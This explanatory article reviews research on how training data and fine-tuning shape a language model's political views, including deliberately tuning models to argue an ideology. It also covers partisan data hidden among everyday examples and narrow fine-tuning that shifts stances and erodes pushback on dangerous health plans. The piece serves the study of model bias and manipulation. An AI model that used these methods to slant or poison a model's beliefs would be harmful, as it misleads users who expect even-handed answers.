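# Tuning language models to hold an ideology or a false worldview, and what it shows about neutral assistants

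## How a language model comes to have a worldview

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token, a piece of text about three-quarters of an English word long on average. The predictions depend on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. An assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude is a language model that a company has trained further to answer questions and follow instructions. Its answers on taxation, evolution or the causes of a war tend to be consistent with one another. A worldview here means a connected set of factual beliefs and value judgements that shapes answers across many subjects.

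Whoever trains a model can choose some of its worldview on purpose. Suppose a think tank wants an assistant that always argues as a libertarian, or a religious school wants one that treats the Earth as 6,000 years old. Whether they could build it, and whether it would keep that view after a user had argued with it for an hour or another company had retrained it to handle customer complaints, depends largely on whether the view came from instructions or from training. One line of instructions can produce the same answer as training on a few thousand documents, but only the training changes the model itself.

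### What training puts into the weights

Most developers keep their training data private, so the process is easiest to follow in a model whose makers released everything. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents one such family of models, which the Allen Institute for AI built in sizes of 7 and 32 billion weights.

Training starts with pretraining, by far the largest stage, which used over 90% of the computing for Olmo 3. The pretraining mix held 5.93 trillion tokens. Web pages made up 76% of it, academic papers and code most of the rest, and Wikipedia and Wikibooks 0.04%. At each step, the training software compares the model's prediction with the actual next token, then adjusts all the weights slightly to make that token more probable. Over trillions of tokens, the model learns facts and associations, such as which arguments usually follow the words "minimum wage". Nobody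 wrote a political line into the data, but some of the team's choices could affect the model's politics. The team kept only English web pages, ranked them with an automatic quality filter, sorted them into 24 topics and set the proportions, with extra weight on science and software.

Web text leans toward the views of whoever publishes the most of it for free. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, searched the Chinese portion of CulturaX, an open collection of web text, for long passages that also appear in news the Chinese state had scripted or curated. They found such passages in 3.1 million documents, which is 1.64% of the total and about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mention political leaders and institutions, the share ranged from 3% to 24%.

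English is less exposed to state media. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) found that state media of every kind supplied under 1% of the English pages examined, compared with 17.8% of the Uyghur pages. But among the English state-media pages, the share from outlets under government editorial control rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. The last jump came mostly from independent publishers blocking the crawlers that collect training text.

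Developers can counter a skew in the training data by filtering it. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes filtering Russian-language data by topic, arguing that Russian law suppresses alternatives to the official view, so an unfiltered crawl would misrepresent the state's position as what Russian speakers think. That may well be right, but the developer is still deciding what its model will treat as normal.

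The next stage is midtraining, in which the model continues training on document-style text before it learns to act as an assistant. The weights change in the same way as in pretraining, but the selection of text differs. Olmo 3 trained on 100 billion tokens at this stage, under 2% of the pretraining amount, with a heavy share of mathematics, code and question-answering. It then trained on a further 50 or 100 billion tokens, depending on model size, to learn to handle long documents.

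A developer can implant a view by adding documents before post-training, and Waight and colleagues did something similar. They continued training Llama 2 13B, an older open model from Meta, on Chinese documents, then gave it ordinary post-training in English. After only 6,400 state-scripted articles, the model's answers to questions in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. Other state-controlled news and random Chinese web pages shifted answers in the same direction, but less strongly. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered yes, while the model trained on scripted news answered no and cited the "people's democracy". Llama 2's earlier training included little Chinese text, so a small number of articles probably had more effect than it would on a model already trained on plenty of Chinese.

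### Turning the text predictor into an assistant

A model fresh from midtraining continues text and does not reliably answer questions. Post-training fixes that, usually by several methods in a row.

The first step is usually supervised fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller, chosen dataset of example requests paired with model answers. The software adjusts the weights to make each example answer more probable given its request. Ettinger and colleagues fine-tuned the 7-billion-weight Olmo 3 on 45.4 billion tokens to produce a version that reasons at length before answering, then trained that version on another 3.4 billion to produce one that answers directly. Each dataset had a little over two million prompts, and the reasoning model's included 290 that taught it facts about its own identity. The team had generated many of the example answers with Chinese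 models, and their cleaning rules removed reasoning that showed an excess of "Chinese political values". They list this rule alongside routine checks for repetition and unclear licences.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) then works on pairs of answers, one chosen and one rejected. In its usual form it minimises

loss = −log σ( β · [ log(π(c)/π₀(c)) − log(π(r)/π₀(r)) ] )

Here π(c) and π(r) are the probabilities that the model in training assigns to the chosen and the rejected answer, and π₀ gives the same probabilities before this stage began. The function σ maps any number to one between 0 and 1, and β sets the strength. The model learns only from the contrast between the two answers. Olmo 3 used between 150,000 and 260,000 pairs. The last stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers, an automatic checker or another language model scores them, and training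 makes high-scoring answers more likely. The reasoning version trained on roughly 100,000 prompts in this stage, mostly for mathematics, code and following instructions.

Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) found in *Value Drifts* that most of the change in a model's opinions during post-training came from supervised fine-tuning, and came early. They saved copies of Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models throughout post-training and asked them 550 value questions. A second model classified the stance of each answer, meaning its position on the disputed question, as support, neutral or oppose. On immigration, training a small Llama on WildChat, a set of real conversations with GPT-3.5, raised the probability of a neutral answer by 0.38, and nearly all of that shift came in the first tenth of the run. The same model trained on Alpaca, a machine-written set of everyday tasks, barely moved toward neutrality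 and became more supportive of immigration. GPT-3.5 tended to give neutral answers, so training on its conversations seems to have passed that tendency to another company's model.

Training on standard preference data changed the model's stances much less, and the formula above explains why. If the chosen and rejected answers both favour immigration, the contrast between them carries almost no information about immigration. When Bhatia and colleagues built pairs whose answers differed in values, preference training did reshape the model's stances.

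Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, looked at the same question from the side of the data. They classified samples of the Olmo 3 datasets, leaving out code and mathematics:

| Olmo 3 stage | Left-leaning documents | Right-leaning documents | Left per right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.8 |
| Midtraining | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.7 |
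| Supervised fine-tuning | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.3 |
| DPO | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.5 |

Post-training data contains less political content than pretraining data, and that content is more one-sided. Across eight policy issues, the balance of opinion in each dataset correlated with the stances of the model at that stage at between 0.91 and 0.96, and the pattern was already present before post-training. I would not use those correlations to decide which stage matters, though.

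The datasets all lean the same way on every issue, so a model would match almost any of them. The two studies are consistent if pretraining largely determines which way a model leans and fine-tuning determines how often its answers show that lean, but neither study tests this directly.

An outsider who has downloaded an open model can afford to change its stances with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a cheap form of fine-tuning that freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. Where the model multiplies by a matrix W, LoRA makes it multiply by W + BA, where B and A are thin matrices whose product has the same shape as W. If W has 4,096 rows and columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. If B and A are 16 wide, they hold about 131,000 numbers between them, less than 1% as many. Removing the addition restores the original model.

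### What enters while the model runs

Two more sources of opinion don't change the model's weights. One is the system prompt, a set of instructions that whoever runs the service places before the conversation, usually out of the user's sight. An example is "Argue from libertarian principles." The model processes the instructions with the user's question, and they make some answers more likely and others less likely. If the operator deletes the instruction, the effect is gone from the next conversation.

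Web retrieval works through the same channel. The software around the model runs a search and pastes the results into the text the model is processing. In Olmo 3, the system prompt describes the available tools, and the results come back under a special label. The tool descriptions, results and conversation must all fit into about 65,000 tokens, roughly a hundred-millionth the size of the pretraining mix.

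That small amount can still determine an answer. Li and colleagues asked models about territorial disputes while giving them articles from different countries' state media, and the answers shifted toward the claims of the country the articles came from. State media in English, which governments aim at foreign readers, had the strongest effect. So even if an assistant's weights don't favor any side in a border dispute, its search results can make its answers favor one.

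### Facts, values and emphasis

A worldview contains factual claims, such as "the Earth is 6,000 years old", and moral judgments, such as "taxation is theft". It also contains a third ingredient that is harder to see. Views on immigration involve all three.

A factual claim answers a question that evidence could settle, such as what the current immigration rate is. A value judgement answers a question about what ought to happen, such as whether the country should stop immigration. Bhatia and colleagues use nearly the same two questions to draw this distinction, and they kept only value questions in their test. Two answers that agree on the facts and recommend nothing can still differ in emphasis and wording. For example, every sentence may be true in two accounts of immigration, even if one opens with pressure on housing and uses the term "illegal immigrants" while the other opens with the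 taxes that newcomers pay and uses "undocumented workers".

Fact-checking will not catch a slant that comes from emphasizing some true facts over others, which is one reason definitions of a neutral assistant differ. For example, Russian state media stress who controls Crimea in practice, while Ukrainian state media stress whose it is under international law. A slant can also come from the choice of subject. Ceron and colleagues found much overlap between left- and right-leaning training documents, but the left-leaning ones dwelt more on minority rights and affordable housing, and the right-leaning ones on taxation, gun laws and Christianity. A model could learn from such documents which problems deserve mention, even if every claim in them were true.

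### What it means for a model to hold a view

Saying that a model holds libertarian views is a much stronger claim than saying it will write a libertarian essay when asked, which is true of almost any assistant.

A model that holds a worldview should apply it broadly. If it holds a young-Earth view, it should apply that view to ice cores, coral reefs and the light of distant stars, even when the question doesn't mention the age of the Earth. The view should also withstand argument, so that a user can't talk the model out of it within a few turns by bringing up radiometric dating or simply insisting. And it should survive later training, such as when a new owner fine-tunes the model on customer complaints. Measures of belief depth, which test how far an implanted claim behaves like ordinary knowledge, also check the model's internal activity.

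A model can pass one of these tests and fail another. A system prompt may lead a model to express a view across many topics, but it doesn't change the weights, so later training has nothing to preserve. Fine-tuning on a few hundred questions about the age of the Earth might produce a model that stubbornly insists the Earth is young but still describes dinosaurs from 100 million years ago when asked about fossils.

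Role-play is different again, because the view depends on the user's request. An assistant asked to play a creationist preacher gives creationist answers until the role-play ends, which can take only a sentence. Asked outside the role-play to help date a rock, the same assistant goes back to standard geology.

The boundary between a role and a view in the weights is not entirely sharp, because the ordinary assistant is also a persona, a character that post-training created and that the model's answers express. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, discuss whether a belief belongs to the underlying model, to a single conversation, or to the model while it inhabits a persona, but they leave the question open. The useful difference in practice is that a new instruction can remove a view that belongs to a role, while removing one in the weights takes more training.

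All this talk of views invites the objection that a language model believes nothing. Smolin and Wilder offer a way to use the word "belief" without answering that. They gave models 500 cases in each of three settings: whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf is secretly the werewolf, and which way the result of a social science experiment went. For every case they used 16 different prompts. Some asked for a probability, others for a decision or a bet. They then tried to account for all the answers to a case with one hidden number z between 0 and 1, the model's degree of belief. For a yes-or-no decision the assumed link was

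logit Pr(yes) = a + b · logit(z), where logit(p) = log(p/(1 − p))

with a and b fixed for each prompt. If a model's answers had no common source, a z estimated from some of them would say little about the rest. For the most capable models it said a lot. Estimates from one group of prompts ranked the answers to the other group correctly in roughly 80% to 95% of comparisons.

Weaker models did noticeably worse, which is a reason to be careful about attributing beliefs to small models like those in the training experiments above. The three settings also involve uncertainty about specific facts, and a settled belief about geology or the state might behave differently.

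These numbers show only successful prediction, so a sceptic can accept them all and still deny that the model believes anything. Philosophers disagree on whether belief requires more. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) describes this disagreement for language agents, which are systems that use a language model to plan and act. On a dispositional account, to believe something is to be disposed to act and reason in certain ways, and such systems can qualify. Psychofunctionalism ties belief to how human cognition actually works, and may exclude a system built so differently. In the behavioural sense, which depends on neither theory, a model "believes" that the Earth is 6,000 years old if that supposition predicts its answers and choices over a wide range of prompts, including prompts where nobody has asked it to pretend.

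## Training a model to argue from a chosen ideology

A model that argues from one ideology is cheap to build. The builder picks a set of positions, collects questions with answers that take those positions, and fine-tunes an existing model on them. The builder can then train the model further on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Researchers have used versions of this recipe since early 2023, and it reliably changes a model's answers about politics. It is much less clear whether the tuned models hold the ideology in the behavioural sense, meaning that it would predict their answers even when nobody has asked for a political opinion.

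### Choosing the positions and writing the answers

The best-known early case is RightWingGPT. Rozado (2023), in *Danger in the Machine*, gave ChatGPT 15 political orientation tests, and 14 of them classed its answers as left-leaning. He then designed RightWingGPT to favour traditional family values, low taxes, light regulation, a strong military and patriotism, and to accept some loss of civil liberties in exchange for protection from crime. Marginal Revolution's *RightWingGPT* (2023) quotes his explanation that he chose this combination as a rough mirror image of ChatGPT's leanings, so the target came from another model's test results rather than a party's programme.

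Rozado fine-tuned Davinci, a close relative of the model behind ChatGPT, on 354 right-leaning answers to political test questions and 224 longer answers (an earlier post of his, quoted in the forum thread *The Crazy Years*, gives 489). He curated the answers by hand, drawing partly on writers such as Thomas Sowell and Milton Friedman, and had another OpenAI model rephrase the questions to enlarge the set. The computing for all the trials, training and testing cost less than $300. The resulting model, RightWingGPT, scored right of centre on tests he had kept out of the training data.

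Rozado built RightWingGPT as a demonstration and later repeated the exercise on a larger scale. *The political preferences of LLMs* (2024) describes fine-tuning GPT-3.5 on 31,848 snippets of right-leaning text, about 6.8 million tokens, taken from magazines such as *National Review*, from books, and from answers that GPT-3.5 was prompted to write. LeftWingGPT was trained on a similar amount of left-leaning text. According to *How Chatbots became Political*, training both models cost about $2,000. Each model moved to the intended side on a set of 11 tests.

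A third model, DepolarizingGPT, was trained on material meant to combine both perspectives and scored near the centre. Rozado points out that a central score is ambiguous, because strong opinions that cancel out give the same score as consistent moderation.

Most later projects have used a language model to write the training answers. *PoliTune* (Agiza, Mostagir and Reda, 2024) started from real posts, with right-leaning ones from Truth Social and left-leaning ones from political forums on Reddit. A large Llama model removed irrelevant posts and wrote a question for each of the rest. Training on the posts alone did not shift the target model well. Adding questions worked better, but the model also copied the posts' short, lower-case, barely argued style. When the Llama model also wrote the answers, using the posts only as starting points, the tuned models produced structured arguments. The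 ideology in this kind of data therefore partly reflects how one model imitates a conservative or a progressive.

### What the two training steps change

Supervised fine-tuning makes the example answers more probable. For a request x and an example answer y with tokens y₁, y₂ and so on up to y_T, it minimises

SFT loss = −[ log π(y₁ | x) + log π(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log π(y_T | x, y₁ … y_T₋₁) ]

Here π(y₂ | x, y₁) is the probability the model assigns to the second token given the request and the first token, and log is the natural logarithm. A token with probability 0.9 adds 0.11 to the loss, while one with probability 0.01 adds 4.6. A fluent model already assigns high probability to most tokens that grammar determines, so the loss comes largely from the content and style of the answers.

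DPO usually starts from the fine-tuned model and adds rejected answers. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced the loss from the previous section. In short form it is −log σ(m), where m is the margin:

m = β · [ log( π(c | x) / π₀(c | x) ) − log( π(r | x) / π₀(r | x) ) ]

As before, c is the chosen answer, r is the rejected one, and π₀ is a copy of the model frozen before this stage. The margin measures how far training has shifted the model from r toward c. The function σ(m) is 1/(1 + e^(−m)), and β, often 0.1, sets how strongly the method keeps the model close to the frozen copy.

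The formula comes from assuming that each answer has a hidden reward and that a human judge prefers c to r with probability σ(reward of c − reward of r). Rafailov and colleagues considered a model that maximises reward minus a penalty, scaled by β, for drifting from the frozen copy. For the best such model, the reward of an answer equals β · log(π/π₀) plus a term that depends only on the request. That term cancels in the subtraction, which leaves m. Ideological tuning doesn't need a judge. The builder marks the partisan answer as chosen in every pair, and the mathematics is the same.

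Suppose a model is asked whether the minimum wage should rise, and it has only three possible answers: against a rise (probability 0.2), a balanced summary (0.6) and in favour (0.2). The builder wants the model to argue as a libertarian, so the answer against a rise is the chosen answer, c, and the balanced summary is the rejected one, r.

At the start, the model and its frozen copy are identical, so m = 0 and the loss is log 2, about 0.693. One update raises log π(c) and lowers log π(r), each with strength β · σ(−m), which is 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. An unrealistically high learning rate of 10 makes the step 0.5, which is large enough to see.

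The model converts three scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all three. Raising log π(c) changes the scores, in the order above, by 0.5 × (0.8, −0.6, −0.2). Lowering log π(r) changes them by 0.5 × (0.2, −0.4, 0.2). Together, these changes add 0.5 to the partisan score, subtract 0.5 from the balanced score and leave the third unchanged.

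| Answer | Before | Raising c only | Full DPO update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against a rise (chosen) | 20% | 32% | 37% |
| Balanced (rejected) | 60% | 48% | 41% |
| In favour (not in the pair) | 20% | 20% | 22% |

The balanced answer's probability falls even in the middle column, because probabilities must add up to one. The second half of the update lowers it directly, by about seven more points. The margin is now 0.1 and the loss about 0.644. Since the loss depends only on the gap between the two answers, it can also fall when both become less probable, provided the rejected one falls faster.

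The answer in favour of a rise gained two points, although it is the answer a libertarian builder wants least. It was neither the chosen nor the rejected answer in the training pair, so nothing in the training discouraged it. If a builder rejects only balanced answers, the model may become more willing to take either side, which is a good reason to reject opposing answers as well.

Training also lowers the probability of anything else the rejected answers have in common. One right-leaning pair from Agiza and colleagues is about how to make sure sources are credible. The chosen answer relies on institutions that "share my values", such as the Heritage Foundation, and on Fox News and Breitbart. The rejected answer cross-checks several news outlets, academic journals and fact-checking sites. Training on that pair makes the model less likely to recommend cross-checking sources, as well as less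 likely to choose left-leaning newspapers.

### How far a thousand answers move a model

In *How Susceptible are Large Language Models to Ideological Manipulation?*, Chen, He and colleagues (2024) measured how far training on one-sided answers about a single topic shifts a model's leaning on other topics. Starting from Pew Research survey questions, they had GPT-4 write roughly 6,000 questions on six topics, each with a left-leaning and a right-leaning answer that didn't state its political leaning. They then fine-tuned Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5 on roughly 1,000 answers from one side of one topic, after removing questions that touched on the other five.

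GPT-4 labelled each of the tuned model's answers as left (−1), neutral (0) or right (+1), and the average gave a score. These are some of the results:

| Model | Trained on | Tested on | Before | After left-leaning data | After right-leaning data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Economy | Economy | −0.78 | −1.00 | +0.94 |
| GPT-3.5 | Race | Science | −0.52 | −0.62 | +0.34 |
| Llama-2-7B | Immigration | Immigration | −0.02 | −0.99 | +0.88 |
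| Llama-2-7B | Race | Science | 0.00 | −0.57 | +0.15 |
| Llama-2-7B | Race | Immigration | −0.02 | −0.75 | +0.09 |

In the second row, training on right-leaning answers about race moved GPT-3.5's answers on science by 0.86, from clearly left to moderately right. The same training moved Llama-2-7B's science answers by only about 0.16. Training Llama on right-leaning answers about immigration even moved it slightly to the left on crime and guns. All of this training text was openly political, and spread from apparently harmless data is a separate phenomenon.

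Chen and colleagues report that right-leaning data produced larger shifts than left-leaning data, and on most topics it did. But the scale runs from −1 (left) to 1 (right), and both models started well to the left on the economy, gender and race, so they had more room to move right. GPT-3.5 started at −0.78 on the economy, so it could move at most 0.22 to the left but up to 1.78 to the right. Llama started almost exactly neutral on immigration, and left- and right-leaning data on that topic moved it about equally far.

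Transfer to Llama's neutral topics even favoured the left. Training on left-leaning data from the other five topics took its immigration score to between −0.74 and −0.82, while right-leaning data took it no higher than +0.22. These results show that a model with a strong lean has more room to move away from it, not that models are easier to push right. Left-leaning answers may well have generalised more easily in Llama.

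The claim that 100 examples are enough comes from a smaller experiment with Llama-2-7B alone. Chen and colleagues trained it on 100 answers about gender and sexuality and tested it on the economy, race and immigration. With left-leaning answers, all three scores moved left, immigration to about −0.7. With right-leaning answers, the economy and race scores moved substantially, but immigration hardly changed until the training set was larger. In another run, they mixed 1,000 partisan answers into 52,000 everyday examples, and the model's scores still shifted substantially. The partisan answers made up only about 2% of that data, a share that people who buy or crowdsource training data could easily miss.

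### Adoption or imitation

A model could get all these scores by learning to sound partisan. Chen and colleagues considered whether the tuned models had done this by picking up phrases that GPT-4 classifies as left or right whatever the topic. They gave the models the 62 human-written statements of the Political Compass, an online quiz with an economic and a social axis, and scored the answers with both the quiz's own method and a different model, Claude 3 Sonnet.

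The shifts mostly persisted. By Claude's scoring, every right-trained GPT-3.5 moved right, by 0.63 to 0.89. The right-trained Llamas moved by 0.03 to 0.34. The smallest shift came from the Llama trained on race, which had moved by 1.34 on the original race questions. Much of Llama's rightward shift seems to depend on how close the test is to the training data.

A bigger problem is that the original test questions came with an instruction to give a response that "reflects a distinct political ideology" and takes a right, left or neutral perspective. The test therefore measured which side a model picks when told to pick one. The same model might answer quite differently when a user asks an ordinary question about science without that instruction.

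In PoliTune, Agiza and colleagues tuned Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B with LoRA on a single graphics card, using 2,800 right-leaning or 2,300 left-leaning preference examples. During training, they asked each model a few questions, such as what it thought of Donald Trump and what its ideology was, and GPT-4 scored the answers from 0 (left) to 20 (right). The scores and the models' positions on the Political Compass moved in the intended direction. But all of these questions ask for political opinions, so a model that was only imitating a partisan could get the same results.

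Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos (2025), in *Adopting Beliefs or Superficial Mimicry?*, went further by varying both the ideology and the task. They defined five positions in American politics, from progressive-left through centre to conservative-right. Neighbouring positions differ in degree. For example, a progressive-left model should argue for banning fossil fuels immediately, and a left-wing one for phasing them out over a decade. The training answers came from statements by 447 politicians, whom the researchers sorted by whose bills they had co-sponsored. They tuned three small models, Phi-2, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, first toward a broad political side and then toward one of the five positions.

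To separate the effect of training from that of role-play, Paschalides and colleagues compared each tuned model with the original model given a prompt that named the ideology. On the economic axis of the Political Compass, which runs from −10 to 10, the progressive-left models were 2.4 points to the left of the centrist ones with prompting and 7.4 points with tuning. Adding the prompt to a tuned model changed little. But neighbouring positions were still hard to tell apart. The progressive-left and left-wing models differed by about one point, which could easily be due to chance.

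The most informative test used 1,000 bills from the US Congress. The models decided whether to co-sponsor each bill, and the researchers placed their records among those of real legislators. If tuning had taught an ideology and not just its slogans, the tuned models should have come closer than the prompted ones to the average politician of their position. They did so in 8 of 15 comparisons, by the distances that Paschalides and colleagues report. The tuned version of Llama-3-8B was closer for four of the five positions, but the tuned version of Phi-2 was farther away for four of the five. This is weak evidence that the models adopted an ideology, given how clearly tuning beat prompting on the quizzes.

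Two features of the design weaken it further. The description of each bill named the sponsor's party, so a model could follow party labels and ignore the contents. The runs without a named ideology also still opened with a system message, used in training too, that told the model it had a "strong and unwavering political ideology" and must reflect only its own political views. The tuned models may have learned to respond to that message in a particular way, which would make the ideology closer to a role they take on when they receive it.

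Van Mulders, Bogaert and Van den Poel (2026) applied the method to a larger model and real parties in *Digital Pantheon*. They wanted to simulate coalition talks after the 2019 election in Flanders, but found ordinary assistants too neutral and agreeable to represent the parties. They split each party's manifesto into passages and had Gemma-3 27B, an open model from Google, turn each passage into a citizen's question, the party's first-person answer, and a rejected answer that was either noncommittal or argued from an opposing ideology. They fine-tuned the same model on the party answers and then applied DPO with β = 0.1, producing a separate LoRA adapter for each party.

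Van Mulders and colleagues argue that supervised fine-tuning gives a model a partisan style but leaves its habit of neutrality intact, and that DPO is needed to remove the habit. The worked example above supports part of this, since only DPO directly lowers the probability of the neutral answer. But supervised fine-tuning also lowers it indirectly. Whether enough probability remains to matter has to be tested, and their results don't include a measurement of neutrality before and after DPO.

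Three of the party models then negotiated over 22 policy areas, with a mediator built from the largest party's model. Another language model traced each clause of the final agreements back to the manifestos. Over three simulations, 57.4% of the clauses came from one party's manifesto, either in full or in a weaker form, and another 13.7% combined proposals from several parties. The remaining 28.9% were errors with no proper source in any manifesto, most of which the models invented during the negotiation.

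These figures don't show how much the training contributed, because the software also searched each party's manifesto at every turn and pasted the relevant passages into the model's prompt. An untuned Gemma with the same passages might have done nearly as well, or might have conceded all its party's positions by the second round. Van Mulders and colleagues leave the comparison with untuned and prompt-only versions to future work. They mention only that in early tests an untuned mediator favoured moderate parties, even when its instructions included each party's voting power.

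### What the studies leave untested

Nearly all of this evidence is opinions that models stated when asked, soon after training. None of these researchers then trained a tuned model for an unrelated job, such as customer service, to see how much of the ideology remained. They also didn't have people try to argue a model out of its position. The coalition talks involved several rounds of disagreement, but each party model got fresh manifesto passages every time.

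The models are also well behind today's best. Apart from OpenAI's Davinci and GPT-3.5, both several generations old, the largest was Gemma-3 27B, and most had 8 billion weights or fewer. Chen and colleagues found that larger models ended up closer to the target ideology and suggested that they are easier to manipulate. But they compared only four models, from three families with different training histories. Only the Llama 2 family offered a fair comparison, and there the 13-billion-weight version ended up further toward the target but often moved less, because it had started further left. This is too little evidence to predict whether a current frontier model would be easier or harder to manipulate.

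The tests also concentrated on policy and values and left out emphasis, the hardest part of a worldview to see. A tuned model could affect its users most through work that doesn't look political. Researchers could test for this by asking the model to summarise a long report on rent control, without mentioning ideology in the prompt, and checking whether it puts different findings first than an untuned copy does.

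## How narrow training data shifts views on unrelated subjects

In the previous section, partisan answers about race also changed a model's answers about science, which is not very surprising because the training text was openly political. Companies usually fine-tune models on more mundane material, such as answers about pricing or office policy. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, found that this kind of material can also shift a model's politics. They call a shift in stance on subjects absent from the fine-tuning data "ideological generalisation". A company could cause it unintentionally, and standard capability tests would probably not reveal it.

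### What the models trained on

Graham and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, on sets of 50 to 200 questions with answers. Their main sets answer the same 200 economics questions in three ways, all in dry academic prose. To a question about the best tax base, the right-leaning answer is that taxing capital discourages investment, the left-leaning answer favours taxing capital because wealth is concentrated at the top, and the balanced answer weighs efficiency against fairness. The resulting models are Econ-Right, Econ-Left and Econ-Balanced. To test whether the details matter, they also made two variants. One rewrites the same answers in ChatGPT's usual tone, and the other, called "applied", has 62 practical business questions on subjects like revenue forecasting.

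Other training sets cover subjects outside economics. Music-Right and Music-Left were trained on 100 short answers about songs and artists. Music-Classical and Music-Popular were trained on 150 answers about musical taste, from a snob for Music-Classical and an enthusiast for Music-Popular. A human resources (HR) set has 50 answers in the style of a diversity-minded consultant. Three food-safety sets contain answers to 100 questions. The answers are accurate in the first set, accurate but in the voice of a wellness magazine in the second, and pseudoscientific in the third.

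Apart from the pseudoscience, the answers are factually defensible. The data passes automatic moderation but still contains political signals. The HR answers call women's higher resignation rate a "systemic issue", and one Music-Right answer recommends songs for children with lyrics that "aren't filthy". Graham and colleagues wrote the Music-Right answers to sound like a conservative, working-class American. Most human readers could guess how the speakers in these answers vote, so the experiments test data that passes a filter, which is a weaker condition than containing no politics.

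### Breadth and amplification

To measure a shift, Graham and colleagues had GPT-4.1 act as a judge and score each answer from 0 (right) to 1 (left). For a prompt p and a subject area k, the shift is

Δₖ(p) = s̄ₖ(p, tuned model) − s̄ₖ(p, original model)

where s̄ is the average score over repeated answers to the same prompt. On 25 economics questions kept out of training, the original model averaged 0.54 and Econ-Right 0.31, so the average shift was 0.31 − 0.54 = −0.23. Econ-Left averaged 0.80, a shift of +0.26. Breadth is the range of subjects on which the average shift differs from zero by more than chance would explain.

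Amplification compares fine-tuning with few-shot prompting, which means putting a few examples in the prompt and leaving the weights alone. Graham and colleagues gave the original model five of the training answers and told it to continue with the same style and values on every topic. Amplification is then

Δ(fine-tuned) − Δ(few-shot)

On criminal justice, Econ-Right shifted by −0.31 and the prompted model by +0.11, a gap of −0.42. The gap is negative because fine-tuning pushed the model further right than prompting did.

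Both economics models shifted in the expected direction on all ten political and cultural subjects tested, including health, education and history before 1900. Everyday subjects such as food and holidays moved too, while control questions about hobbies and practical skills barely did. The smaller, more businesslike datasets had nearly as much effect:

| Model | Training examples | Mean shift | Extreme answers to open questions |
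|---|---|---|---|
| Econ-Right | 200 | −0.19 | 28% |
| Econ-Left | 200 | +0.17 | 1% |
| Econ-Right, applied | 62 | −0.14 | 8% |
| Econ-Left, applied | 62 | +0.13 | 0% |
| HR | 50 | +0.15 | 0% |

The HR model's shift was about 90% of Econ-Left's, from a quarter as many examples.

Graham and colleagues suggest few-shot prompting as a way to preview the effects of fine-tuning without training a model. It worked well for Econ-Left, producing an average shift of about +0.15, against +0.20 from fine-tuning in the same comparison. It failed for Econ-Right, where the prompted model moved by only about −0.01 on average, shifted clearly rightward on just three of the ten subjects, and moved left on criminal justice. A company relying on this preview would have missed most of the rightward shift that fine-tuning produced.

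### Extreme answers

The last column of the table comes from eight questions of the form "What do you think about immigrants?", each asked 20 times. The original GPT-4.1 never gave an answer that the judge labelled extreme. Econ-Right gave such answers 28% of the time and Music-Right 51%. Econ-Right attributed remaining racial disparities mostly to differences in skills and preferences. The uncertainty is large because there were only eight questions, and the 95% interval for Econ-Right runs from 7% to 48%.

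Most of the eight questions name groups that right-wing extremists target, so the low figures for left-trained models are not very reassuring. Graham and colleagues also used 85 prompts designed to draw out extreme left-wing views on subjects such as revolutionary violence. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average extremity of the answers was 0.11 for the original model and 0.37 for Econ-Left. Econ-Right scored 0.31 on these prompts, slightly more than its 0.28 on a matching right-wing set. Fine-tuning seems to have weakened GPT-4.1's general caution as well as shifting its politics.

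When the right-leaning economics answers made the same arguments in ChatGPT's usual voice, the rate of extreme answers to the open questions fell from 28% to 2%.

Tone alone also had a large effect in the food-safety experiment, where the judge scored answers from 0 (rigorous) to 1 (credulous). Training on accurate advice in a wellness voice raised scores by 0.49 on health questions and by 0.55 even on architecture questions. But it also raised scores on the control questions about hobbies by 0.27, so part of the increase probably reflects the voice rather than false beliefs.

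A test with 40 dangerous delusions and plans, such as skipping chemotherapy, is more informative. The original model scored an average of 0.74 for pushing back, the wellness-voiced model 0.58, and the pseudoscience model 0.10. The pseudoscience model also lost 16.2 percentage points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Every other model stayed within one point of the original's 94.6%, so a company that checked only for lost ability would see nothing wrong with them.

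### Whether the judge created the effect

GPT-4.1 was both the model under test and the judge, and it has political leanings. If it scores every answer 0.05 too far left, that constant bias cancels out when one score is subtracted from the other. It would be more serious if the judge reacted to vocabulary, for example by treating any answer that mentions incentives as right-wing. The tuned models could then get different scores without having changed their positions.

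To score answers without a judge, Graham and colleagues turned each of 159 questions into a choice between a left-leaning and a right-leaning option, answered with a single letter. Econ-Right chose the left-leaning option 23% of the time, Econ-Balanced 60% and Econ-Left 84%. The results don't include the original GPT-4.1, so they show a wide gap between the three models but not how far training moved each one.

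The researchers also compared each model's answers to 1,506 Pew Research Center survey questions with those of Democrats and Republicans. The original model was closer to Democrats by 0.047. That gap was 0.008 for Econ-Right, 0.072 for Econ-Left and −0.058 for Music-Right, which was closer to Republicans. Answers about guns shifted a lot, while those about trust in science hardly changed. The vocabulary objection therefore can't explain the whole effect, although the judge's scores may still exaggerate how large it is or how even it is across subjects.

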